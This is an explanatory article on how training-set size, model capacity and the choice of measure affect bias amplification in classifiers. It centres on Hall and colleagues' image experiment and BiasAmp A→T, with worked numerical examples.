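# Training-set size and bias amplification in classifiers

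## What bias amplification is and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into classes. It learns from a training set, a collection of examples that people have already labelled, and it can pick up links between a class and a social group that are present in those labels. Bias amplification occurs when the classifier's predictions link the class to the group more strongly than the labels do. The bias then comes partly from the model and its training, not only from the data. A larger training set usually makes a classifier more accurate, but it does not always reduce amplification. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found that amplification first rose and then fell as the training set grew, while accuracy rose throughout.

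*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports a much-cited case of amplification. The researchers used imSitu, a collection of photographs for which annotators recorded an activity and who was carrying it out, and trained a model to predict both from the image. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training photographs but 16% in the model's predictions for images it had not seen. About 46% of the 212 activities showed amplification. Across activities, the share of the gender that was more common in the training set grew by 5 percentage points on average. Where that gender already made up more than 70% of the training examples, the average increase was 7.2 points.

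That model is long out of date, but in *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a language model that grades pupils' written science answers. The model widened the gap in top marks between English learners and other pupils.

### Class, group and dataset bias

The class is what the model predicts, such as the activity in a photograph. The group is the attribute whose link with the class is being studied, such as gender. An image usually contains both class cues, which help reveal the class (e.g. a frying pan), and group cues, which help reveal the group (e.g. a face or clothing).

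The simplest setting has two equally common classes and two equally large groups, with each group favouring a different class. Dataset bias, written ε, measures how strongly group and class are associated in the data. Within each group, the favoured class has rate ½ + ε and the other ½ − ε. At ε = 0 the group carries no information about the class, and at ε = ½ it determines the class. Bias amplification is the amount by which the association between group and class is stronger in the model's predictions than in the labels. When that amount is negative, the model reduces the bias.

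### Which way the influence runs

Zhao and colleagues measured the link between women and cooking as the women's share of the people the model labeled as cooking. Because the model predicted activity and gender together, this share may have risen from about two-thirds to 0.84 because the model predicted cooking too often when a woman was in the picture, or because it labeled cooks as women too often.

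*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this mixture can be badly misleading. It re-examined the 2017 predictions for COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, where the original score for keyboards had risen toward men from 0.70 to 0.83. In pictures of men, the model had predicted keyboards too rarely (0.20% of the time, against a true 0.32%). The excess came from the gender guesses, so repairing the object detector would not have addressed the cause. In pictures with keyboards, the model guessed "man" 78% of the time when 70% would have been right.

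Wang and Russakovsky therefore split the measure in two. BiasAmp T→A captures the influence of the class (T, for task) on the predicted group. BiasAmp A→T captures the influence of the group (A, for attribute) on the predicted class, taking each person's recorded group as given. Hall and colleagues used BiasAmp A→T, which makes it the natural default for questions about training-set size. Its formula is

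$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T}=\frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,\,t}\Big(y_{at}\,\Delta_{at}-(1-y_{at})\,\Delta_{at}\Big)$$

The formula averages over every pairing of a group *a* with a class *t*. The term $\Delta_{at}$ is the rate at which the model predicts class *t* within group *a*, minus the true rate of class *t* in that group. The term $y_{at}$ sets the sign. It equals 1 if the group and the class occur together in the data more often than they would by chance (P(*a* and *t*) > P(*a*)P(*t*)), and 0 otherwise. Predicting an over-represented pairing still more often counts as amplification, as does predicting an under-represented pairing still less often.

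The comparison with chance matters when one group is larger. Men outnumber women in COCO by about 2.5 to 1 and appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens. The 2017 score compares that 56% with 50% and so treats ovens as linked with men, although men appear with ovens less often than their overall numbers would suggest. When the model linked ovens even more closely with women, the 2017 score was −0.10.

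### A worked example

Wang and Russakovsky use a toy dataset with photographs of 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting. The favoured class (painting for women, not painting for men) makes up ¾ of each group, so ε = ¼. Suppose a model predicts painting for 34 of the women and 8 of the men.

| Group and class | In the labels | In the predictions | Δ | y | Contribution |
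|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, painting | 30 of 40 | 34 of 40 | +0.10 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Women, not painting | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Men, painting | 10 of 40 | 8 of 40 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Men, not painting | 30 of 40 | 32 of 40 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.30, and dividing by the four pairings gives a BiasAmp A→T of 0.075.

With two classes there is a quicker route. Whoever the model adds to one class it removes from the other, so the rows come in matching pairs and the formula shrinks to half the change in the gap between the groups. In the labels, the women's painting rate is 50 points above the men's. In the predictions it is 65 points above, and half of the extra 15 points is 0.075. Because the gap in the labels equals 2ε, the result for balanced classes is

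BiasAmp A→T = ½ × (gap between the groups in predicted rates) − ε

Wang and colleagues report the whole change in the gap instead of half, so their figures are twice as large. Their grading model scored between 0.0073 and 0.0156 on five test questions, or roughly 0.004 to 0.008 in the units of Wang and Russakovsky. They also show which mistakes affect the score. In the painting example, amplification grows when the model wrongly predicts painting more often for women than for men, and when it misses real painting more often for men than for women. Opposite mistakes within the same group cancel out, so a model can make many errors and still score zero.

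### Three reference values

The short formula gives three reference scores for any ε above zero. A model that guesses at random predicts each class equally often in both groups, so the gap in its predictions is zero and it scores −ε, as does a model that predicts the same class for every example. A model that predicts every example correctly reproduces the gap of 2ε and scores 0. A model that always predicts the group's favoured class produces a gap of 1 and scores ½ − ε, the highest possible value. For the painting data, the three scores are −0.25, 0 and +0.25.

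The maximum possible amplification falls as dataset bias rises, reaching zero at ε = ½, because a link that is already strong can't be exaggerated much further.

An ordinary step in classification can lead a model to predict from the group alone. Most classifiers first compute a probability for each class and then apply a threshold, often one half, to get a single answer, called a hard prediction. Suppose a model can detect only gender in the photographs. Its best option is to give every woman a 75% probability of painting and every man 25%. On average, those probabilities match the labels exactly. After thresholding, however, every woman becomes a painter and no man does, and BiasAmp A→T, which works on hard predictions, reaches its maximum. This model is right 75% of the time. Another model could assign painting at random to 30 of the women and 10 of the men, which would reduce its amplification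 to zero, but its expected accuracy would be only 62.5%. Pursuing accuracy can therefore lead to amplification when the class cues are weak.

The choice of threshold also affects the score in practice. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the 2017 COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true share was 71.2%. They moved the threshold until the two shares matched and changed nothing else, and the overall 2017 score fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

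Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training sample that do not hold for new examples, and the risk is greatest when the sample is small. Hall and colleagues therefore computed amplification on test images that the model had not trained on. Regularization limits how closely a model can fit its training set by penalizing large weights. Hall and colleagues used a form called weight decay.

Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification can also vary considerably between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, even when accuracy barely changes. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, which 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed omitted.

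### Why a score of zero does not make a model fair

A score of zero means that the predictions are as biased as the labels. In the painting example, a perfect model classifies 75% of the women and 25% of the men as painters, which is harmless if the labels record what people in photographs were really doing. But if the labels recorded whom a prejudiced employer had hired, a perfect model would reproduce the prejudice and still score zero. Similarly, Hall and colleagues point out that when the data favour one group, a model with zero amplification must violate demographic parity, the requirement that all groups receive an outcome at the same rate.

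Wang and Russakovsky give a real example, COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. They compared two racial groups and found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold. But at every realistic threshold, the groups differed greatly in false positives, people the tool rated high-risk who did not reoffend. The records behind such tools come largely from arrests, so matching those records is a doubtful goal.

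Some tasks have no true label to match. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in blanks in sentences about occupations, then measured how strongly the occupation influenced the model's choice of pronoun (the T→A direction). The same outputs scored +0.137 against a baseline of equal numbers of "he" and "she" but −0.125 against American labour statistics, so whether the model amplified bias depended on the baseline the researchers chose.

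### Other quantities with the same name

Several papers use "bias amplification" to mean something else. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) uses it to mean the over-prediction of a class, measured as the share of examples that the model puts in the class minus the share that actually belongs there. This definition does not involve groups.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap in error between two groups when they share one model with the gap when each group has a separate model. The first gap is divided by the second, and a ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

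Another measure is the group gap, a difference between groups in accuracy or false positives, for example. Group gaps describe the model's output but don't show how much of the difference was already in the labels. An accuracy gap also doesn't distinguish over-prediction from under-prediction. If a model is always right about the men, the gap can be the same whether it labels too many women as painters or too few.

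Four simple models of the painting data show how far these quantities can come apart.

| Model | BiasAmp A→T | Over-prediction of painting | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses gender alone | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts painting | −0.25 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The model that uses only gender has the worst possible bias amplification, even though it predicts painting exactly as often as painting occurs and errs equally often on women and men. The model that always predicts painting does very badly on those two measures, but by the amplification measure it strongly reduces bias.

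Even measures of the link between group and class can disagree about the sign. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, trained nine image models on a subset of imSitu. The 2017 score was positive for seven of them, while BiasAmp A→T was negative for all nine. They also object that BiasAmp A→T cannot detect amplification when the labels are balanced. At ε = 0 no pairing is over-represented, the changes within each group cancel, and the score is zero whatever the model does. Balanced labels may still leave a hidden link in the data. For example, if most of the women who cook wear hairnets and most of the men who cook do not, a model could pick up the connection even if no annotator recorded hairnets.

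Their alternative trains a small auxiliary model to guess the class from the group, once with the true labels and once with the predictions, and compares how well it does in each case. Before the comparison, they randomly flip some true labels until these are only as accurate as the predictions, so that ordinary errors are not counted as a change in bias. They concede that BiasAmp A→T is the better choice where equal rates matter more than equal numbers. For example, if 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants get the job, the data count as unbiased under BiasAmp A→T but not under their own measure.

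The choice of measure matters a good deal when studying the effect of more data, because different measures can move in different directions as the training set grows. Leino and colleagues observed one form of over-prediction shrinking as the number of examples increased. In the theory of Subramonian and colleagues, the ratio can be high when data are plentiful, even though the shared model's error gap has dropped well below its peak, because the denominator, the gap between the separate models, has become very small.

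## The experiment that found a rise and then a fall

Researchers cannot choose how strongly gender and activity are correlated in photographs of real people, so Hall and colleagues built an artificial image task in which they could set the dataset bias exactly. They then varied the training conditions, including network size and the number of training images, and measured BiasAmp A→T each time.

### The task and the training runs

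The images came from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, such as apples, buses and whales. Its training set holds 50,000 images, 500 of each kind. Hall and colleagues split the 100 kinds at random into two halves, which became the positive and negative classes. The model had to predict which class an image belonged to.

Hall and colleagues formed two groups by inverting some of the images, which replaces every colour with its opposite, as in a photographic negative. According to their slides, they inverted a share ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones. With ε = ¼, for example, 25% of the positive images and 75% of the negative images would be inverted, a link as strong as the one between gender and painting in the worked example. The two classes are the same size, so the two groups are too, and the short formula for BiasAmp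 A→T applies.

The models were ResNets, image-recognition networks with shortcut connections that let information skip layers. The training-size experiment used a 110-layer version. On the full training set, each model trained for 500 epochs, or passes over the data. Random cropping, flipping and resizing varied the images during training.

Hall and colleagues drew stratified subsets containing 10% to 100% of the images, each with the same mix of classes. A network normally adjusts its weights after each small batch of images, so one pass over a smaller set, called an epoch, brings fewer updates. To keep the number of updates equal, they multiplied the number of epochs by 1/p when training on a fraction p of the images. They trained 20 models at each size, which helps separate the effect of size from the random variation between runs that Wang and Russakovsky had warned about.

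| | Smallest set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Images of each kind of object | about 50 | 500 |
| Passes over the set | 5,000 | 500 |
| Images processed in total | 25 million | 25 million |
| Images that go against the group's pattern, if ε = ¼ | 1,250 | 12,500 |

### Accuracy and amplification

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training images, while bias amplification rose at first and then fell.

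Hall and colleagues plot this result as a curve and describe amplification at very small training-set sizes as "reduced", which does not establish that it fell below zero. A drop from 0.06 to 0.02 would fit that description as well as a drop from 0.06 to −0.02. They also do not state the value of ε used for the curve. Without it, even an exact score would be hard to judge, because the highest possible score is ½ − ε.

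A model can become more accurate and more biased at the same time because opposite errors cancel out in the score. When the groups are equally large, BiasAmp A→T is exactly the share of images that the model wrongly moves into the class their group favours (errors toward the pattern) minus the share that it wrongly moves out of that class (errors against it). Some invented figures show how this can produce a rise and then a fall:

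| Training set | Errors toward the pattern | Errors against it | Total errors | BiasAmp A→T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17% | 13% | 30% | 0.04 |
| Medium | 16% | 9% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Large | 9% | 6% | 15% | 0.03 |

Between the small and medium sets, the model mostly gets rid of errors against the pattern, so the remaining errors are more one-sided. Between the medium and large sets, it mostly gets rid of errors toward the pattern. By the same arithmetic, amplification can never exceed the total error rate. A model that is 95% accurate can score at most 0.05, so amplification must eventually fall if accuracy keeps rising toward 100%.

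The arithmetic does not explain why the errors become more one-sided and then less so. Hall and colleagues offer explanations for both ends of the curve only as conjecture. They also found that amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class. More images might help a network learn the harder class cues and so rely less on colour, which could explain the fall at the upper end. At the lower end, a network that has learned little about either class or group would make predictions closer to random guesses, which score −ε. Testing these ideas would require measuring how well the network recognizes the class and the group separately at each training-set size.

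### Overconfidence

Hall and colleagues also found that amplification correlates with overconfidence. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than the probabilities it assigns to its answers imply, for example if only 80% of the answers to which it gives a 95% probability are correct.

Overconfidence that only pushes a network's probabilities away from one half cannot cause amplification by itself. If 60% becomes 80% and 40% becomes 20%, every probability stays on the same side of the threshold, so the hard predictions do not change and neither does BiasAmp A→T. For the same reason, correcting a finished model's confidence by pulling all its probabilities back toward one half will not reduce its amplification.

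A shared cause is more likely. Overfitting is one candidate, since it could make a network overconfident and also distort its use of group cues. But overfitting is usually worst with the fewest training images, where Hall and colleagues found reduced amplification, so it does not easily explain the rising part of the curve.

### Model capacity

A network's capacity is its ability to fit complicated patterns, and it generally increases with the number of layers and weights. When Hall and colleagues varied capacity, amplification followed a V shape, falling as the networks grew from the smallest sizes and then rising again.

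In the training-size experiment, amplification rose and then fell as images were added. The order would be reversed if capacity per training image were all that mattered. Adding images reduces that capacity, as shrinking the network does, so a developer who kept the same model and collected more data would in that case move along the V from right to left, and amplification would fall and then rise.

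The two results can be partly reconciled. The fall in amplification toward 50,000 images may correspond to the right-hand side of the V, where a network too large for its data becomes better matched to it. Nothing in the V corresponds to the rise from 5,000 images, so the number of images must also matter in some other way, perhaps by determining how well the network learns any cues at all.

The left-hand side of the V suggests that more images will not help if a small network amplifies bias because it cannot represent the difficult class cues. The V may not hold for all tasks. For Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits, the theory of Subramonian and colleagues predicts that larger models reduce bias when one model serves both groups, although their measure is based on errors rather than BiasAmp A→T.

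### How much the design can show

Hall and colleagues knew the group of every image with certainty, controlled the bias and repeated each run many times. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that amplification can rise and fall while accuracy improves, though it is much less certain that it usually does.

The experiment covers a narrow range of training-set sizes. The "very small" set has 5,000 images, more than many organisations have for their own classification tasks, and the "very large" set has 50,000, which is modest by current standards. The curve does not show what happens with 200 images or with 5 million, so it is unclear whether amplification would keep falling to zero as the set grows or level off above it.

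Giving every model the same number of updates also makes the result for the smallest set harder to interpret. If every model had trained for 500 epochs, those with 5,000 images would have received only a tenth of the updates, and their low amplification might have reflected too little training. Equalizing the updates avoids that problem, but these models trained on each image 5,000 times instead of 500. That much repetition makes it far easier for a deep network to memorize individual images, even with random cropping and flipping. The result therefore combines the effect of having few images with the effect of repeating them very often.

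This could matter a good deal, because Hall and colleagues found that amplification varies greatly during training. Developers often stop training when accuracy on a separate set of images no longer improves. The left-hand side of the curve might look different if the experiment had used that rule. A second series of runs with the same number of epochs at every training-set size would help show how much of the rise depends on the training schedule.

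The task also favours amplification. A random half of CIFAR-100 has no common shape or texture. If apples, buses and whales are all in the positive class, the network has to learn the kinds of object more or less one by one. Colour inversion, by contrast, affects the whole image and works the same way for every kind of object. The group is therefore probably much easier to recognize than the class. Hall and colleagues found most amplification under that condition. In a task with clearer class cues, the peak might be lower, occur at a smaller training-set size or not appear at all.

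Real groups differ from inverted images in other ways. Signs of gender in a photograph vary from person to person, may be hidden, and can overlap with signs of the activity, as when a uniform suggests both a job and a gender. In Hall and colleagues' task, the group cue is always present and is separate from the features that identify the object. The training-size result also comes from a single architecture, so it does not show how a different kind of network or a language model would behave.

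Hall and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their workshop slides, which end with a call to extend the work to "multi-class settings with real-world biases". Training-set size is not among the four research questions in the slides, but the abstract of the workshop version, *Bias Amplification in Image Classification*, lists the amount of training data among the factors correlated with amplification.

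### Evidence from other data and models

No study published between 2023 and 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with the same measure over a similar range of training-set sizes. Several studies have varied the amount of data while measuring something related. They give some support to the lower end of the curve and very little to the peak.

The closest test with text comes from Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict from a short biography which of 28 occupations a person had. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies). For each sample, they trained a model on 70% of the biographies and tested it on the rest, which gave 200 models in total.

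Jourdan and colleagues measured group gaps, including the difference between women and men in how often the model predicted an occupation. The percentages of women and men in each occupation were the same in every sample, so the gap in the labels stayed nearly constant. A change in the average gap in predictions therefore indicates a change in amplification.

The average gaps depended on sample size, but Jourdan and colleagues do not describe a rise followed by a fall. Their main finding is that the gaps were unstable. With 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, some samples produced gaps in the opposite direction from most others. A developer who trained a single model on a small sample could easily mistake a chance result like this for a real effect of size.

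Jourdan and colleagues' figures for surgeons also suggest how small samples can weaken a link between gender and predicted occupation. Surgeons made up about 3.4% of the biographies. In the test data, the models predicted "surgeon" 41 times at the smallest sample size and 903 times at the largest, which was roughly 1.4% and 2.5% of people. When a model rarely predicts an occupation for anyone, the difference between its rates for men and women tends to be small too. This cannot explain the result of Hall and colleagues, whose two classes were equally common, but it could matter in many real tasks. The two studies also used different training schedules. Jourdan and colleagues trained for five epochs at every size, so the models trained on their largest samples received about 12 times as many updates as those trained on their smallest.

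Simulated data give clearer evidence that links are weaker with small training sets. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, created data in which one feature influenced both group and outcome, a second influenced only the outcome, and three were irrelevant. They trained boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on 100 to 10,000 examples and repeated each configuration 1,000 times.

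On average, both the simpler and the more complex models understated the true gap between the groups. More data reduced this shortfall but did not quickly remove it. These models used decision trees and stopped training early, so a model trained on little data can understate the gap without being a deep network or making thousands of passes over the same examples. However, Rudoler and colleagues compared average probabilities for this result, not hard predictions. Their comparison therefore excluded the effect of thresholding, which can turn accurate probabilities into strongly amplified predictions, so the absence of a reported peak is weak evidence against one.

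*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) uses the same directional measure to compare models that learned from different data before being fine-tuned, or trained further, on a new task. The difference in bias between two such models grew on COCO when the number of fine-tuning images increased from 1,000 to 10,000, but shrank on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The COCO result suggests that more data does not always override what a model learned earlier. It does not contradict Hall and colleagues' curve, because the difference between two models can grow even while amplification falls in both.

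*Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) trained networks on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of two image collections. It reports accuracy only on test images that fit the bias, such as smiling faces that are also young and female if those traits go together in the training data. For UrbanCars, a collection of car images with biased backgrounds, this accuracy rose from 80.0% with 10% of the data to 92.4% with all of it. For CelebA, it rose from 94.0% to 99.2% with half the data, then fell to 98.4% with all of it.

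The CelebA figures cannot establish a similar rise and fall, though they may look like a small one. A network that gets better at recognizing smiles will score higher on these images whether or not it relies more on age and gender. Calculating amplification would require the corresponding results for images that go against the bias.

*Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (2024) compares measured bias in training data with measured bias in the resulting models. The correlation between the two weakened as the training samples grew, and the study concludes that models with enough data can avoid some of the bias in their training set. But the weaker correlation may have a simpler explanation. Large samples from the same source resemble one another, so their measured bias varies little, and this low variation could weaken the correlation even if the models reproduced the bias as closely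 as before.

### How researchers regard the study now

Researchers who study how training creates bias still cite the study, but mainly for its other results. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers should explain how behaviour develops during training instead of correcting it afterwards. They cite Hall and colleagues for the findings on capacity, overconfidence and the relative difficulty of recognizing group and class, but do not mention the training-size result. They also note that the study covers only classifiers in controlled settings.

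Biderman and colleagues think fairness research is behind other areas in predicting the outcome of training. Their example is an image generator meant to show women in each profession as often as they appear in American labour statistics. Matching the training images to those statistics is not enough, and no current method reliably produces the desired rate.

They also point out that large language models are trained in several stages, each of which could amplify, preserve or dampen bias. A curve from a classifier trained in one stage on a fixed set of labels therefore cannot be assumed to hold for such a model, where additional data might enter at any stage and have a different effect at each.

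## Why very small training sets amplify less

Hall and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the low amplification they found with very small training sets. They think a network trained on few images learns accidental patterns in them and misses real ones, including the link between group and class. A network that hasn't learned this link can't exaggerate it. Simple arithmetic shows how failing to learn the link could produce the rising part of the curve, and what else could produce it.

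### An accounting model

Suppose a classifier sorts images into two equally common classes, and the images come from two groups of equal size. For a share *c* of the test images, the classifier predicts the true class. For a share *g*, it predicts the group's favoured class. For the remaining share *r*, its answer is no better than a coin toss, so *c* + *g* + *r* = 1. Assume that these shares are the same for every combination of class and group.

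The random share includes any literal guesses, as well as answers that depend on chance patterns in the training sample, since those patterns are unrelated to class or group in new images.

Within each group, the model predicts the favoured class at a rate of *c*(½ + ε) + *g* + *r*/2. The true rate is ½ + ε. The difference between the two is the amplification score, because all four pairings of group and class shift by the same amount. Replacing *c* with 1 − *g* − *r* gives

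BiasAmp A→T = *g*(½ − ε) − *r*ε

Reliance on the group pushes the score up, guessing pulls it down, and correct predictions leave it unchanged. Going by the group gives the right answer for a share ½ + ε of images and a coin toss for half of them, so

accuracy = *c* + *g*(½ + ε) + *r*/2

The shares in the next table are invented. They are based on ε = 0.3, which means 80% of images fit their group's pattern and 20% go against it.

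| Training set | *c* | *g* | *r* | BiasAmp A→T | Accuracy | Accuracy on images that fit the pattern | Accuracy on images that go against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.17 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.07 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.014 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Amplification rises and then falls while accuracy keeps rising. This happens only if guessing fades before reliance on the group does. If the model learned to use the group almost at once, the small set might instead have shares of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Amplification would then start at 0.13, with an accuracy of 0.79, and fall without rising first.

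The balance also depends on the dataset bias. The score is positive only if *g* is more than 0.25 times *r* at ε = 0.1, 1.5 times *r* at ε = 0.3, and 4 times *r* at ε = 0.4. With strongly biased data, a little guessing can therefore cancel out a lot of reliance on the group.

### Evidence from small samples of personal records

The best evidence that models rely less on the group when data are scarce comes from tables of personal records. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) used Adult (American census records), a Dutch census and COMPAS (data on reoffending). For each sample size, they drew 30 samples, trained a model on each and averaged the results. The COMPAS samples ranged from 10 to 2,000 people.

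One experiment on strong bias used a version of the Adult dataset in which 90% of the men and 10% of the women had the positive outcome (ε = 0.4). The models were logistic regressions, which compute a probability from a weighted sum of the features. Smaller samples produced smaller gaps between men and women on every measure except one, with gaps up to 0.38 smaller than those from the largest training sets. This difference shrank when the two groups' outcome rates were closer together, and it almost disappeared when both were 50%. The same happens in the accounting model, where guessing lowers the score by *r*ε, which is zero when ε = 0.

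Zhioua and colleagues also tracked how much sex contributed to the predictions. It contributed little in models trained on small samples and more as sample size grew. This is what one would expect if models guess when trained on little data and rely on group membership when trained on more. The test is fairly demanding because sex is a column in these records, so even the small-sample models could have used it without having to infer it from pixels.

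These results concern group gaps, not BiasAmp A→T. In the accounting model, however, two of these gaps equal *g*, the gap in false positives and the gap in true positives (the share of people with the positive outcome whom the classifier correctly identifies). Under that model, a gap that grows with sample size would mean that the classifier relies more on the group.

The gap in total error rate is less informative, because a model that predicts from sex alone can have the same error rate for men and women, as in the painting example. The gap in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people with the positive outcome above the others, has the same weakness. Such a model gives everyone of the same sex the same score, so its AUC is the same for men and women.

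Zhioua and colleagues recommend error rate and AUC for small samples because these measures changed least with sample size. But a measure may be stable because it does not detect the problem. Based on their unstable results with small samples of biographies, Jourdan and colleagues instead recommend the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a class. This gap varied less than their other measures, and BiasAmp A→T is also based on it.

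An earlier paper, *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhioua and Binkytė, 2023), used the same three datasets without altering the outcome rates. The gaps at small sample sizes again differed from those at large ones, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. This held for most measures and for five kinds of classifier, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, so the effect is not limited to logistic regression.

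The curves for the altered data mostly rise, without the later fall that Hall and colleagues observed. The missing fall is not surprising, because when 90% of men and 10% of women have the positive outcome, a model that stopped using sex would probably lose accuracy. The results therefore support an explanation of only the initial rise. They also come from simple models and often tiny samples, and a 110-layer network trained on 5,000 images could behave differently.

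### Could the networks have learned the group from 5,000 images?

Colour inversion is an easy cue to spot. Hall and colleagues trained a network specifically to recognize it, and the network was right for 96% of CIFAR-100 images. Perhaps 5,000 images are enough to learn such an easy cue, even if they are too few to learn 100 kinds of object.

Several experiments make this plausible. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used training sets of 3,430 computer-drawn images of shapes in various colours and textures. A linear classifier fitted to the internal activity of an untrained ResNet-50 identified the colours perfectly. In another task, with only 256 training examples, an easy feature in some cases suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

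A network may not need many examples of the cue either. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training images from one class. In training sets of 50,000 or more images, altering one to three was enough for the network to associate the pattern with that class. Patterns spread across the whole image generally had a stronger effect than small ones, and inversion changes the whole image.

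*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a mathematical result for a two-layer network. The class depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, and neither input is useful alone. A third input usually matches the class and serves as a shortcut. The paper proves that the network can end up following the shortcut even with as much data as it would need to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that do not. In the accounting model, *g* would be close to 1.

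However, if early learning of the group cue were the only factor, amplification would be highest with the smallest training sets, and it is not. The explanation could still hold if the networks relied heavily on inversion but also made many random errors, which hid that reliance in the score. Two sets of invented shares, again at ε = 0.3, show the difference.

| Explanation for a low score | *c* | *g* | *r* | BiasAmp A→T | Accuracy on images that fit the pattern | Accuracy on images that go against it |
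|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little reliance on the group | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.17 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Strong reliance, hidden by guessing | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | +0.015 | 0.825 | 0.225 |

Both scores are below the medium set's 0.07 in the first table. But the second model relies on the group more than the medium-set model does, and it misclassifies more than three-quarters of the images that go against the pattern.

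The experiments on easy cues do not show which case applies to the 5,000-image networks. Inversion is harder to recognize in natural photographs than colour is in simple drawings, because the network must learn what normal colouring looks like. Yang and colleagues put their pattern on images from only one class, whereas inverted images appear in both. Their network could also learn the classes from tens of thousands of ordinary images.

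LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof applies only when examples that go against the shortcut become vanishingly rare. With a weaker correlation, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the real rule. Their network also receives new examples at every step, whereas Hall and colleagues' networks saw the same images repeatedly.

Recognizing the cue poorly would also lower the score. If a network classifies by inversion alone and recognizes it correctly in a share *q* of images, it scores *q* − (½ + ε). At ε = 0.3, it amplifies bias only if it recognizes inversion more than 80% of the time. With the 96% that Hall and colleagues measured, it would score 0.16, but at 75% it would score −0.05. On CIFAR-100, they found slightly negative amplification when they trained networks with ε = ½, where inversion determines the class completely. They attribute this to mistakes in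 recognizing inversion.

Their other results give mixed support to their overfitting explanation. The smallest training sets produced the most overconfident networks, which is consistent with overfitting. But networks trained on the full set learned to use inversion very early. At ε = 0.3, they quickly became accurate on images that fit the pattern, while accuracy on the others was very low at first. Training briefly therefore does not produce the low amplification that a small training set does. With 5,000 images, the low score must come from having few images or from repeating them constantly.

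On balance, weak reliance on the group is a good explanation for why classifiers trained on small samples of personal records amplify bias less. For the image networks, this explanation is plausible but untested.

### What would decide the question

In the accounting model, *g* equals accuracy on images that fit the pattern minus accuracy on images that go against it, and *r* equals twice the error rate on images that fit it. Hall and colleagues split accuracy in this way to follow networks during training. Doing the same at every training-set size would show whether the networks trained on 5,000 images relied little on inversion or relied on it heavily while making many random errors.

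A researcher could also invert each test image, or restore it if it was already inverted, and see whether the prediction changes. If the classifier relies on the group, more predictions should change toward the class that the image's new group favours, whereas random errors should produce changes in both directions. Yang and colleagues used a similar test. They added their pattern to test images and counted how often the probability of the associated class rose by more than a set amount.

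A third experiment would train a network to recognize inversion from the same 5,000 images. If it did badly, the networks in the original experiment probably could not have relied much on inversion. If it did well, the other two measurements would still be necessary, because a network that can learn a cue may not use it to predict the class.

### Why the low score is no benefit

In the first table, the small-set model dampens bias and the medium-set model amplifies it, but both correctly classify only 45% of the images that go against the pattern. The small-set model scores lower on amplification because it makes many more mistakes on images that fit the pattern. Its predictions are no better for anyone and worse for most people.

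Experiments also show that scarce data can harm the group with the worst predictions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with ordinary training on Colored MNIST, accuracy for this group was 60% with 1,000 examples and 76% with 5,000. The extra errors can also fall unequally on the two groups. In the theory of Subramonian and colleagues, having more features than training examples can increase their error-based measure of amplification in models with many parameters.

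A low score can also hide bias in the source of the data. Suppose an organisation tests a model trained on a small pilot sample, finds little difference between men and women, and then collects more records. If the records are strongly biased, the difference may appear only once the model has enough data to learn it. Zhioua and colleagues warn that models trained on small samples can understate discrimination in this way.

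Checking the labels directly is a more reliable way to detect bias than examining a model trained on them. Suppose the true rate of positive outcomes is 90% for men and 10% for women. In a sample of 70 men and 30 women, the gap in the labels would usually be within about 13 percentage points of the true 80-point gap. The bias would be obvious in the labels even if the model barely showed it.

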